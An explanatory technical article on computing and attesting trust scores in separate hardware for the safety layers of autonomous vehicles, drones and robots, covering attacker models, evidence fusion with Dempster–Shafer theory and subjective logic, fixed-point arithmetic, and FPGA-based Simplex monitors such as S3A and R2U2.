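# Hardware-Rooted Trust and Attestation for Safety Layers in Autonomous Vehicles, Drones and Robots

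## Safety layers, compromised software and the case for a hardware root of trust

Autonomous vehicles, drones and robots run a great deal of software between their sensors and their actuators (the motors, brakes and steering). Some also have a safety layer, which checks each command before it reaches the actuators and limits or blocks any that break its rules. Some safety layers also compute a trust score, usually from 0 to 1, that rates how far the platform can rely on its sensors and computers at that moment. When the score falls, a car may slow down and pull over, or a drone may hover or land. Hardware-rooted trust is the proposal to compute this score in separate hardware with its own cryptographic keys, so that software on the main computer cannot alter or forge a score without leaving evidence.

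The proposal addresses the concern that attackers can reach the main computer. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, points out that compromised control software can change how a machine behaves physically, and calls for runtime checks and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) counts runtime monitors and fallback policies among the evidence that a system is safe. But the easiest place to run a monitor is the main computer, which is also the attacker's target.

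### A delivery drone with compromised software

A delivery drone might have two computers. A small autopilot board keeps it level, while a larger companion computer runs Linux, plans the route, reads the obstacle sensor and communicates with the operator by radio. The operating system, middleware and autonomy programs on the companion computer are called the host software.

In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) built a quadcopter along these lines, with a Raspberry Pi as the companion computer and a serial cable to the autopilot. They confirmed that, without further protection, any process on the companion computer could crash the aircraft or take control of it by sending the autopilot a forced "disarm" command or manual steering commands. In another test, the path-planning program was supposed to steer the drone around an obstacle that came into the sensor's view partway through the mission.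 The drone failed this test when they killed the program after take-off.

Suppose the safety layer is one more program on the companion computer. It compares the satellite position with the motion sensors, and when the two disagree it drops the score from 0.95 to 0.30, a level at which the rules allow only hovering and landing. An attacker who controls the operating system can change the memory of any program running under it, and so can overwrite the 0.30 with 0.95. The attacker can also patch the program to return 0.95 every time, or feed it invented sensor readings. The log is on the same computer's disk, so the attacker can replace the low scores with high ones, and an investigator who later recovers the drone will find a record of an uneventful flight. If the program signs its log, the signing key is probably in the program's memory, so the attacker can give the forged entries valid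 signatures.

An attacker in this position could bypass the safety layer and send commands straight to the autopilot, as the quadcopter test showed. The attacker would still have reason to tamper with the score, because the operator may be watching it from the ground and would intervene if it fell, and because people will use the log as evidence in any later dispute.

One remedy is to keep the critical program on the same computer but isolate it from the operating system. Habeeb and Chen moved the drone's path planner into an enclave, a protected area whose memory and processor time Linux does not control. After that, they could no longer make the drone hit the obstacle, even by crashing Linux.

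Other designs anchor the trust score itself in hardware. *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)* (Oktenli, 2026) ties a continuously updated score to a security chip, and a companion component translates the score into five tiers of permitted operation. *BLADE-AGENT-HSM* (Oktenli, 2026) similarly binds an AI agent's authority level, audit record and tamper state to the same kind of chip. Both are early work by a single author. SATA is a simulation that has not yet been tested with hardware in the loop, and BLADE-AGENT-HSM is a reference design with an emulator but no tested device. Evidence on whether the approach works therefore has to come mostly from its individual parts, which other people have built, measured and attacked for years.

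### Hashes, keys, chips and roles

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 version. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. In this field, a measurement is a hash of code or configuration that a device records for later comparison with an approved value.

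Digital signatures use a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature over exactly those bytes. The check does not establish whether the message is true, so a false value of 0.95 passes just as an accurate 0.30 does.

A nonce is an unpredictable number used only once. The verifier sends a nonce and the device includes it in its signed reply, so a recording of an earlier reply fails because it contains a different nonce. This guarantees freshness only roughly, because the device must have signed the reply after the nonce was created, but the values it signed may be older.

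A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip containing small logic elements and switchable wiring. A configuration file called the bitstream sets the connections, usually at power-up, and the chip then behaves as that circuit. The circuit needs no operating system, which is a large part of its appeal for a safety layer.

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip (or firmware inside a processor that does the same job) that stores keys, holds measurements and signs reports about them. It keeps the measurements in special registers. Software cannot simply write a value into such a register; it can only extend it, which means that the TPM hashes the old value together with the new measurement $m$:

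$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Each value therefore depends on all earlier inputs and their order. Malicious code that runs late in start-up can add to the register, but it cannot make the register hold the value that an uncompromised start-up would have produced.

In attestation, a device sends a signed report of its measurements, and another party decides whether to trust the device. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The attester is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values and issues a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. On the drone, the attester would be the hardware that computes the score, and the verifier might be a server at the delivery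 company. The relying party might be the gate, the circuit or relay that lets commands through to the motors. In a similar use case from the document, a controller connected to dangerous equipment accepts commands only from devices that can show they are uncompromised.

The same document divides the attester into a part that measures and a part that is measured. It assumes the two are isolated enough that the measured part cannot forge evidence about itself. The drone whose safety layer is an ordinary Linux program does not meet this assumption, because one operating system controls both parts. A TPM alone does not fix this. As Birkholz and colleagues note, a TPM does not collect measurements, so another component has to supply them. If an attacker controls that component, the TPM will sign a report about whatever the attacker supplied.

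The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the security of the system. Engineers try to keep it small so that people can examine it properly, though even a small base can contain serious mistakes. Habeeb and Chen put their trusted operating system at about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux.

The root of trust is the lowest part of the base, and the rest of the system relies on the assumption that it behaves correctly. A typical start-up sequence shows why one is needed. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and each later stage measures the next. Nothing measures the read-only code, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer's assurance that it is sound. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes the physical platform in its report IR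 8320 as the first layer of protection, which helps to make the controls above it trustworthy. The report concerns data centres and edge computing, where the machines, unlike drones, are usually behind a locked door.

### Resisting, responding to and revealing tampering

Vendors use several words beginning with "tamper", and the differences between them affect what anyone can claim. Weingart's distinctions for hardware in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) are still useful. Tamper-resistant equipment is hard to break into, like a cash machine with a thick steel case. Tamper-responsive equipment ("tamper responding", in his wording) detects an intrusion and reacts, like a burglar alarm. If no guard is nearby, the device may react by erasing its secrets. Tamper-evident equipment only ensures that a break-in leaves traces. His example is a white paint that bleeds red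 when someone cuts or scratches it.

The US government's FIPS 140-3 standard for cryptographic hardware arranges the same ideas into increasing levels of protection. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to the standard for a chip that combines processors with FPGA logic, says that level 2 requires tamper evidence. Level 3 adds detection at removable covers and doors and the immediate erasure of unprotected keys, and level 4 extends detection and response to the whole enclosure. AMD leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the finished product, so a drone maker is responsible for them however good the chip is.

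Data can be tamper-evident too. If a device signs its scores and links them in sequence, an attacker can still delete or alter the file, but anyone who checks will detect the tampering. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones and the systems that manage their traffic, calls for "tamper-proof" logs, but signatures cannot prevent tampering. Al-Refai and colleagues use the more accurate term "tamper-evident" and treat such logs as a condition of holding anyone accountable. Hardware-rooted scores likewise only make tampering detectable. They cannot reverse the harm they record, such as the loss of a parcel in a hijacking.

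Weingart added that tamper evidence works only if somebody has a policy of inspecting for it and follows it, since otherwise nobody will find the evidence.

### Three attackers

Whether tampering can be detected depends on the attacker. Oktenli defines three classes of attacker, A1 to A3, and roughly the same classes appear in most of the security literature.

The network attacker (A1) can listen to the drone's radio traffic and drop, delay, replay or inject messages, but has no code running on board. This attacker might target the trust score by recording the signed report from a good flight and replaying it during a bad one.

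The operating-system attacker (A2) has full control of the host software but no physical access to the device. Habeeb and Chen define their adversary this way, giving it kernel privileges, the power to schedule any process and configure any interrupt, and access to every memory address that the hardware does not specifically protect. On a typical drone, the radio link runs through the host, so this attacker also controls which messages leave the aircraft and can block even evidence that it cannot forge.

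The physical attacker (A3) can open the device, attach probes to it, disturb its power supply or clock, or swap parts. Delivery drones are unusually exposed to such attacks because they land in strangers' gardens, and a thief can take one home and work on it for months. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession enables a number of attacks, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises but distrust the same model when someone else has it. Habeeb and Chen put physical attacks outside their scope, and Oktenli lists them as an open gap.

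Hardware-rooted trust is mainly meant to defend against an attacker who has compromised the operating system. A network attacker is weaker, and signatures with nonces already provide much of the protection needed against replayed or altered messages. A physical attacker targets the hardware root of trust itself, which the other defences assume to be sound.

### The argument in six premises

If separate hardware computes the trust score and signs it with a key that the host software cannot use, then an attacker who controls the host software cannot undetectably change a score or the history of scores. This inference requires six premises, and designers do not always state all of them.

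1. The hardware computes the score where the host software cannot write. This premise removes the simplest attack on the drone, in which the operating system overwrites 0.30 with 0.95. It has to cover the intermediate results and the settings of the calculation as well as the final number, since an attacker who can move the threshold has no need to touch the score.

2. The logic loaded there is the approved logic. Isolation protects a bad circuit as well as a good one. If an attacker can get the FPGA to load a bitstream that always outputs 0.95, the host never has to interfere again. The premise is there so that a verifier can connect a score to a particular design that somebody has reviewed.

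3. A key that the host cannot use binds each score to that logic, to its place in the sequence and to its time. The score has to travel through the host's memory, disk and radio on its way to anyone else, and this premise protects it on the journey. Binding it to the logic stops the host from making up scores of its own. The place in the sequence exposes deletions and reordering, and the time exposes an old score that someone presents as current. "Cannot use" is stricter than "cannot read": a host that can ask the hardware to sign any number it likes has no need to steal the key.

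4. The readings that enter the calculation are those that the sensors produced. Everything up to this point could hold while the score describes a flight that never happened. On many platforms the sensor data passes through drivers on the host before it gets to any safety hardware, and an attacker there can replace it. The premise covers only the path from the sensor inwards. A false satellite signal that fools the receiver itself is a separate problem, since the receiver then faithfully passes on a wrong position.

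5. Something outside the compromised software checks the evidence in time and acts on it. This is Weingart's inspection policy carried over to a moving machine, and it turns detectable tampering into detected tampering. For an investigation after a crash, "in time" can mean weeks. For a drone on its way to the wrong address it means seconds, and whatever does the checking must be able to do something about the result. Birkholz and colleagues describe one such arrangement for ordinary computers, a protected timer that forces a reboot unless it receives regular, fresh attestation results.

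6. The root of trust is intact. The isolation, the record of which logic is loaded and the secrecy of the signing key all depend on some chip working as its manufacturer describes, with keys that nobody copied in the factory or extracted later. This premise is where the physical attacker comes in, along with design flaws that need no physical access at all. Oktenli states it openly as a condition: the security results for SATA hold for network and operating-system attackers "with an intact TPM root of trust".

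## What a trust score measures and how it is computed

The six premises all protect the trust score, and its usefulness depends on what goes into it. Designers use "trust score" for two rather different quantities.

### Intact devices and consistent readings

One kind of score summarises the results of the platform's recent attestations. *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)* computes this kind of score using a sliding window over a signed chain of attestation records. In a simple version, a camera module that passed 19 of its last 20 checks would score 0.95. This kind of score measures whether the devices still run approved software.

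The other kind of trust score measures how well the sensors agree. The safety layer compares what the lidar (a laser range-finder), the camera and the motion sensors report about the same scene, and lowers the score when they diverge. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a design for a small wheeled robot, uses a score of this kind. Its documentation also calls the scoring component SATA, here short for "Sensor-Anchored Trust Assessment", so a claim about SATA could refer to either score.

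Slides by IRT SystemX, a French research institute, describe a scheme in which a roadside server rates each vehicle using its security evidence and reports of misbehaviour. A vehicle that receives data runs its own plausibility checks on it and uses the server's rating of the sender as one more input.

Neither kind of score measures whether the readings are true. A satellite receiver picking up a false signal still passes every attestation. If fog hides a cable from both the camera and the lidar, neither detects it, so their readings agree. If one sensor disagrees with all the others, the disagreement alone doesn't show which side is wrong.

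5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from an association of car and telecommunications companies, splits the claim that a sensor is trustworthy into two propositions: that the sensor delivers its data with integrity, and that its measurements are accurate. The paper's worked example covers only integrity.

### Dempster's rule

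Oktenli's designs compute the agreement score with Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Each source spreads a total mass of 1 over the possible answers and may leave some of it undecided. In ordinary probability, a source that gives 0.7 to "sound" has to give 0.3 to "faulty". In Dempster–Shafer theory, it can give 0.1 to "faulty" and leave the remaining 0.2 undecided for lack of evidence.

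To combine two sources, multiply every mass from the first by every mass from the second. Each product goes to the answer that is compatible with both. Products with no compatible answer make up the conflict $K$, which the rule discards before scaling the rest back up to 1:

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

Suppose the question is whether the delivery drone's obstacle sensing is sound. The lidar assigns 0.7 to sound, 0.1 to faulty and 0.2 to undecided, and the camera assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The nine products are:

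| | Camera: sound 0.6 | Camera: faulty 0.2 | Camera: undecided 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar: sound 0.7 | 0.42 sound | 0.14 conflict | 0.14 sound |
| Lidar: faulty 0.1 | 0.06 conflict | 0.02 faulty | 0.02 faulty |
| Lidar: undecided 0.2 | 0.12 sound | 0.04 faulty | 0.04 undecided |

The conflict is 0.20, which leaves 0.80. The remaining products are 0.68 for sound, 0.08 for faulty and 0.04 for undecided, and dividing each by 0.80 gives fused values of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Because both sources favoured "sound", the fused belief in it is stronger than the belief from either source alone.

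If the camera instead assigns 0.1 to sound, 0.7 to faulty and 0.2 to undecided, the conflict rises to 0.50, and the fused values are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Belief in "sound" drops a lot, as it should. But the undecided share is only 0.08, lower than the 0.2 in each source, even though the sources now contradict each other. After scaling, the fused values don't show this contradiction, so a designer who wants to act on it has to read $K$ separately.

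Dempster's rule also takes the masses as given. Someone has to decide whether a certain pattern of lidar returns gets a mass of 0.7 or 0.5, and any error in that choice carries over into the fused score.

### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published the best-known objection in 1979. In his example, one doctor gives a patient 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a brain tumour, and a second gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis to which both give any weight, so the only nonzero product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict is 0.9999, and the scaling step turns 0.0001 into 1, so the rule assigns full belief to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

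Defenders of the rule reply that this is the right answer given these inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it a mass of zero, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both doctors are reliable, only the tumour is left. On this view, the mistake was letting a fallible source assign a mass of zero.

That seems logically correct, but it puts a heavy burden on whoever writes the sensor checks, especially when there is an attacker. One compromised input that reports full certainty overrides any uncompromised source that is less than certain. Suppose malware in the camera's driver assigns 1.0 to "sound", while the lidar assigns 0.1 to "sound", 0.7 to "faulty" and 0.2 to "undecided". The conflict is 0.70, all the remaining mass is on "sound", and the fused score is 1.0.

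A second reply is to discount each source before combining. If each doctor's masses shrink by a tenth and the difference goes to "undecided", the fused belief in a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get about 0.47 each. Discounting helps less against the compromised camera. Capping its claim at 0.9, with 0.1 undecided, still leaves a fused score of 0.76. The rover's designer evidently wanted more than fusion alone, since the published rules also penalise disagreement and let a single sensor veto.

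Other authors changed the rule itself. Ronald Yager's 1987 version skips the scaling and moves the conflict into "undecided". The contradictory lidar and camera then give 0.23 for sound, 0.23 for faulty and 0.54 for undecided, which reflects the platform's evidence more accurately. However, the agreeing pair scores only 0.68 instead of 0.85. With three or more sources, the result of Yager's rule also depends on the order of combination. Dempster's own rule gives the same result in any order, although 5GAA lists order dependence among the weaknesses of Dempster–Shafer theory.

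### Sensors that are not independent

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent, which is probably a bigger problem for a vehicle than Zadeh's example. If a software error enters the lidar's result into the calculation twice, the rule counts the copy as independent evidence. Belief in "sound" then rises from 0.70 to 0.90 with no new information, and to 0.96 if the result is entered a third time.

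Real sensors are rarely exact copies, but they are exposed to the same fog and low sun, and they share a power supply, a clock and often a device driver on the host. Their errors therefore tend to occur together, which makes the fused score overconfident when it is most needed.

*Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) reports a simulation of how dependence between sources affects a related problem. A vehicle combined its own object tracks with tracks from roadside sensors. When the sources were uncorrelated, a naive method that treated them as independent scored 0.86 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 0.60 for the vehicle alone. Under heavy correlation the naive method fell to 0.62, losing almost all the benefit of collaboration, while a method that allows for unknown correlation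 fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. The size of the effect may differ for trust scores, but treating correlated sources as independent is the same mistake in both cases.

### Subjective logic and the CONNECT project

The main alternative in vehicle research is subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed. An opinion about a proposition consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, with $b+d+u=1$, plus a base rate $a$ that says how likely the proposition is before any evidence arrives. So far this looks much like the masses above. One difference is an explicit route from counted evidence to an opinion. With $r$ positive and $s$ negative observations,

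$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $W$ is usually 2. Two passed checks and one failed check give (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The camera module that passed 19 of 20 checks gets about (0.86, 0.05, 0.09), and a new module that passed its only check gets (0.33, 0, 0.67), where a simple pass rate would give it a perfect score. To get a single number, a designer can use the projected probability $P=b+au$.

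The other difference is that designers can choose among several rules for combining opinions. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence and suits independent sources. Averaging fusion suits dependent sources, so averaging the lidar's opinion with a copy of itself leaves the opinion unchanged. Another rule turns conflict between opinions into uncertainty. However, Kargl (2022) notes in *Automotive Trust Models* that belief constraint fusion is equivalent to Dempster's rule, so choosing it reintroduces Zadeh's problem.

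Researchers have tried subjective logic on real vehicles. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) used it to combine four checks on information from roadside units in a real-world experiment, and *Functionality Assessment Framework* (2025) applied it to data from an automated vehicle.

CONNECT, an EU-funded project that began in September 2022, built a trust assessment framework on it. CORDIS's *Continuous and Efficient Cooperative Trust Management for Resilient CCAM*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site, describes two phases. At design time, engineers model the likely attacks, choose which evidence to monitor and set a required trust level. While the vehicle is running, attestation and misbehaviour detection collect that evidence inside protected areas of the processor, and the framework compares the resulting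 score with the required level. CORDIS's report for the period to August 2025 describes the scores as anchored to hardware roots of trust, so CONNECT closely resembles the proposal examined here.

5GAA builds on CONNECT's work and gives a full example in which vehicle A must use position data from vehicle B to decide whether to brake automatically.

1. A checks B's software against a list of approved hashes. The check passes, so A's opinion of B is (0.33, 0, 0.67).
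2. B vouches for its own position sensor with complete trust, (1, 0, 0). A discounts this by its projected trust in B, which is 0.33 plus half of 0.67, and gets (0.66, 0, 0.34).
3. A also has three pieces of direct evidence, concerning transmission errors, network disruption and attested isolation of B's programs. Two are positive and one is negative, which gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).
4. Cumulative fusion of the last two opinions gives (0.66, 0.11, 0.23).

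Step 2 deserves some suspicion because it turns a single passed check into a belief of 0.66. It assumes that B trusts its own sensor completely, and the base rate of 0.5 counts half of A's uncertainty about B in B's favour.

The example requires a belief of at least 0.52, a disbelief of at most 0.175 and an uncertainty of at most 0.4. The belief threshold comes from a standard automotive risk assessment. It is a baseline of 0.2 plus two steps of 0.16, because the worst relevant risk is at level three of five. The disbelief threshold is 1 minus a weighted impact rating of 0.825. The fused opinion meets all three thresholds, so the vehicle may brake.

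With one positive and two negative pieces of direct evidence, 5GAA reports (0.43, 0.20, 0.37), which fails on both belief and disbelief. Those figures match a plain average of the two opinions, not the cumulative rule that reproduces the passing case. Cumulative fusion would give about (0.55, 0.23, 0.23), which passes on belief and fails only on disbelief. Both rules lead to the same decision here, but the choice of rule could change the decision in other cases.

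The input weights are just as open to choice. *WIP: A Trust Assessment Method for In-Vehicular Networks using Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues, 2024) weights each security control by how far it reduces the total risk to a component. In its example, the total is 18 points. Secure boot, which checks software at start-up, removes 4 points and gets a weight of 0.15. MACsec, which protects traffic on the vehicle's network, removes 8 and gets 0.30. The method is at least explicit, but the risk levels are made up for illustration, and a real assessment would still depend on engineers' ratings. The paper also limits the method to components and says that trust in the data itself needs other evidence.

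### From score to permission

A score has no effect until a rule converts it into limits on what the platform may do. The simplest rule is a single threshold, such as allowing full autonomy above 0.7. But a score that fluctuates between 0.69 and 0.71 would switch the platform between modes several times a second, and each switch is a small hazard.

The rover's published rules guard against this in several ways. There are four levels: A3 is full autonomy, A2 imposes speed limits and cautious routes, A1 allows only holding position or returning to base, and A0 disables the motors. The rover moves down a level when the score falls below 0.6, moves up only when it rises above 0.8, and stays at its current level in between. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep boilers from repeatedly switching on and off. A dwell timer sets a minimum time at each level before the rover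 can move up, and a separate guard allows at most two transitions in any ten seconds.

If the score is the belief in "sound", it is 0.85 when the lidar and camera agree. At that score, a rover at A3 stays there, and a rover at A2 may move up once its dwell timer has run out. When the camera changes its verdict, the score falls to 0.46 and the rover moves down. The lidar's verdict alone gives 0.70, which lies between the thresholds and would change nothing, but counting that verdict twice gives 0.90, which would permit an upgrade. Under Yager's rule, even the agreeing lidar and camera give only 0.68, which is below the 0.8 needed for an upgrade. Thresholds that suit one fusion rule can therefore be badly wrong for another.

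Read literally, the guard also counts downgrades. If the rover steps down one level at a time and the score stays at 0.46, it can go from A3 to A2 to A1, but must then wait for the ten-second window to end before it can enter A0 and disable its motors. A watchdog timer can also force A0, but limiting only upgrades would be safer.

The score itself also falls quickly and recovers slowly. The published rules don't give rates, so this example assumes that each update moves the score halfway towards a lower fused value but only a twentieth of the way towards a higher one. If the score starts at 0.85 and the fused value drops to 0.46, the score falls below 0.6 in two updates. If it settles at 0.46 and the sensors then agree again at 0.85, it needs 41 updates to get back above 0.8. At ten updates a second, the fall takes 0.2 seconds and the recovery takes about four seconds.

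*Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) defends a similar asymmetry by analogy with human relationships, where one bad act does great damage and repair is slow. More practically, slow recovery also prevents an attacker from restoring full autonomy just by making the sensors agree for a moment. However, someone who can cause a brief disagreement every few seconds can keep the platform restricted indefinitely. A drone, for example, might have to hover until its battery forces it to land.

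There is little evidence on how well these rules work. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), the project's technical report, lists 350 simulated runs across seven fault scenarios, and physical assembly was still in progress in March 2026. In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, Oktenli (2026) applied the same scoring to a simulated drone, which detected a collapse of trust in under 200 milliseconds and changed level in about 150 milliseconds. Those times come from the simulation's clock, not hardware.

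The rover also computes its score on a Raspberry Pi, alongside the route planner, while a separate microcontroller enforces the resulting limits. An attacker who controls the Pi could supply a score of 0.85, so the design fails the first premise. *BLADE-AV Governance Node* (2026), a related design for cars, assigns the fusion and hysteresis to an FPGA, but its results are also only simulated.

### What fixed-point arithmetic changes

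When the calculation runs on an FPGA, designers often use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers divided by an agreed denominator, because floating-point numbers take more logic and time. With eight fractional bits, the denominator is 256, and the lidar's masses of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 become 179, 26 and 51. The effect is negligible for the agreeing sensors, whose fused score stays within 0.003 of 0.85, but fixed-point arithmetic causes problems in the special cases.

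The designer has to round the thresholds, for example, because neither 0.6 nor 0.8 is a whole number of 256ths. The safe choice is to round thresholds up and scores down, so that rounding errors can only reduce autonomy.

Division causes a worse problem. In Zadeh's example, the only nonzero product is about 0.0001. If the circuit truncates each product to eight bits, this becomes zero, and the scaling step divides zero by zero. The designer must decide in advance what the circuit outputs in that case. A sensible rule is to check the conflict before dividing and drop to the lowest level if the conflict exceeds a limit.

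Slow recovery can stall without any visible error. At the illustrative rate above, each update adds a twentieth of the remaining gap. Once the gap is below 20/256, that increment is less than 1/256, and a circuit that stores the score in steps of 1/256 and rounds down adds nothing. A score climbing towards 0.85 therefore sticks at about 0.78, just below the upgrade threshold, and the platform never regains full autonomy. Storing the running score with sixteen fractional bits would fix this.

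Whole-number arithmetic makes the score easier to check. The same inputs always give exactly the same bits, so an investigator can recompute a score from the logged inputs and expect an exact match. Floating-point results can differ slightly with the compiler or the order of operations. With eight-bit masses, the two-sensor calculation has only about 1.1 billion possible input pairs, few enough for the designer to test every one.

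## Computing the score in an FPGA, out of the software's reach

The first premise is that the hardware computes the score in a place the host software cannot write to. Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, to run controllers they cannot fully verify.

A Simplex system has three parts. The complex controller normally operates the machine and performs well, but it is too complicated to verify. The safety controller is much simpler and can do little more than keep the machine out of danger. The decision module monitors the machine and switches to the safety controller when the complex controller is about to cause an unsafe state. On the delivery drone, the route planner would be the complex controller, and the safety controller might only be able to hover and land.

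The switch has to happen while the safety controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, worked out this point for a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. They described its state by a vector $x$ of two angles and two angular speeds, and estimated a set of states from which the safety controller can restore balance:

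$$x^{T}Px<1$$

The matrix $P$ defines an ellipsoid around the balanced position, and the left-hand side is an index of instability. The monitor switched to the safety controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to a neural network only when the index fell below 0.1. This is hysteresis again, applied to the machine's physical state instead of a trust score. One bad command could still move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state it can't recover from, so the monitor should ideally check the predicted next state. Nesti and colleagues left out this check, partly to save computing time, and never saw the problem in their tests.

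Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as application programs on one computer. Their safety also depended on the operating system, which could stop the decision module or overwrite its memory. In 2009, Stanley Bak and colleagues published System-Level Simplex, which removed this dependence by moving the safety controller and the decision module onto an FPGA. Only the complex controller stayed on the main processor.

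### The S3A experiment

Simplex had mostly been meant to contain bugs. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) used the FPGA version against malware. Its main example was Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings.

Their test machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motorised cart keeps moving underneath it. A program on a Linux PC calculated the motor command 50 times a second, but the PC had no direct connection to the pendulum. The sensors and the motor were connected to an FPGA through a small microcontroller. The FPGA copied the sensor readings into memory that the PC could read, and the PC wrote its command back to the FPGA. The PC could only propose commands, because the decision module on the FPGA chose between the PC's command and one from the safety controller, which ran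 on the same FPGA.

The FPGA also checked how long the PC's program took, because malicious code takes time to run. The PC sent a message at the start and end of each calculation and more messages while it was idle. A state machine on the FPGA timed the calculation, the idle loop and the interval between calculations. If a message came too early or too late, the FPGA switched to the safety controller.

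To set the limits, Mohan and colleagues ran the control code 100,000 times. After a slower start, most runs took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a range of about 0.6 microseconds. Delays on the connection between the PC and the FPGA added about the same amount of variation, so the FPGA accepted calculations lasting from 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds.

They then imitated malicious code by adding arithmetic loops to the control program. Even the shortest loop pushed the execution time out of the band, which would trigger the switch to the safety controller. The FPGA needed at most 5.7 microseconds to detect a missing message. According to the paper, it would catch any change of 0.6 microseconds, but this seems slightly optimistic, because a calculation that normally takes 4.8 microseconds could grow by 0.9 before reaching the limit.

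For comparison, they turned off the timing check and sent the motor its maximum voltage in the worst direction. The decision module, now using only the pendulum's movement, took five control periods to react. At 50 Hz that is 100 milliseconds, although a table in the paper gives 10 milliseconds.

The timing check worked under favourable conditions. Mohan and colleagues disabled interrupts while the control code ran, gave it its own processor core and switched off the neighbouring core. The code had few branches and hardly varied in length. Modern autonomy software is much less regular. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the round trip from the safety side to the neural network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. A timing band wide enough for that would give malicious code several milliseconds to run.

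A more basic problem is that the monitored PC sends the timing messages itself. An attacker with full control of the PC could replace the control code with something of the same length and send every message on time. The added loops didn't do this. Mohan and colleagues recognise that attackers may imitate such signals, and they suggest letting the FPGA read the processor's counter directly for a related check based on instruction counts. The timing check also didn't cover the two other cores, where the rest of Linux ran.

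An attacker who evades the timing check still has to get a harmful command past the decision module, which is the stronger part of the design. But the decision module protects only against dangers that its designers anticipated. Stuxnet switched motors between very high and very low speeds, and a decision module without a rule against this would have let the commands through. The design also assumes that the FPGA works correctly and that only authorised engineers can access it.

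### R2U2 and estimates of sensor health

The FPGA in S3A made a yes-or-no decision. R2U2, a monitor that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and two universities developed for uncrewed aircraft, produces something closer to a trust score. In *R2U2* (2015), Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier tested it with simulated flights and the flight computer of a DragonEye, a small NASA aircraft.

R2U2 processes data in three stages. The first filters sensor readings and commands and reduces them to true-or-false statements, such as "the aircraft is oscillating". The second compares these statements with rules in temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. One rule detects an attacker who sends the aircraft a harmful control setting. Its core is:

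$$C \wedge \Diamond_{[0,1200]}\,\Box_{[0,300]}\,O$$

$C$ means that the aircraft has received a command to change a setting, and $O$ means that it is oscillating. The diamond stands for "at some time in this interval" and the square for "throughout this interval". The formula is therefore true if the aircraft receives such a command and, within 1,200 time steps (four minutes at five samples a second), begins an oscillation that lasts at least 300 steps (one minute). Neither event is suspicious alone, since operators change settings legitimately and turbulence can shake an aircraft.

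The third stage is a Bayesian network, which estimates the probable causes of what the rules have found. A sudden change in measured altitude could come from a failing barometer, a failing laser altimeter or a false satellite signal. If the barometer and the laser agree while the satellite signal strength jumps, a false signal becomes more likely. The network also gives the probability that each sensor is healthy, which a safety layer could use as a trust score. Unlike Dempster–Shafer theory, the network needs a prior estimate of how reliable each component is.

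In the tests, R2U2 detected harmful settings, an attempt to take over the aircraft by radio and a false satellite signal. Schumann and colleagues describe the FPGA monitor as "not re-programmable in-flight by attackers", but they explicitly leave out attacks through compromised flight software. The monitored values came from that software over a serial line, so an attacker who controlled the software could have sent R2U2 made-up flight data.

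The monitor also relied on software. *R2U2* (Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann, 2017), a longer account, explains that the signal processing and Bayesian reasoning ran as programs during the experiments, although FPGA versions existed. These programs ran on the monitor's own board, which had Ubuntu Linux installed and was separate from the flight computer, but much of the calculation still took place outside the FPGA logic.

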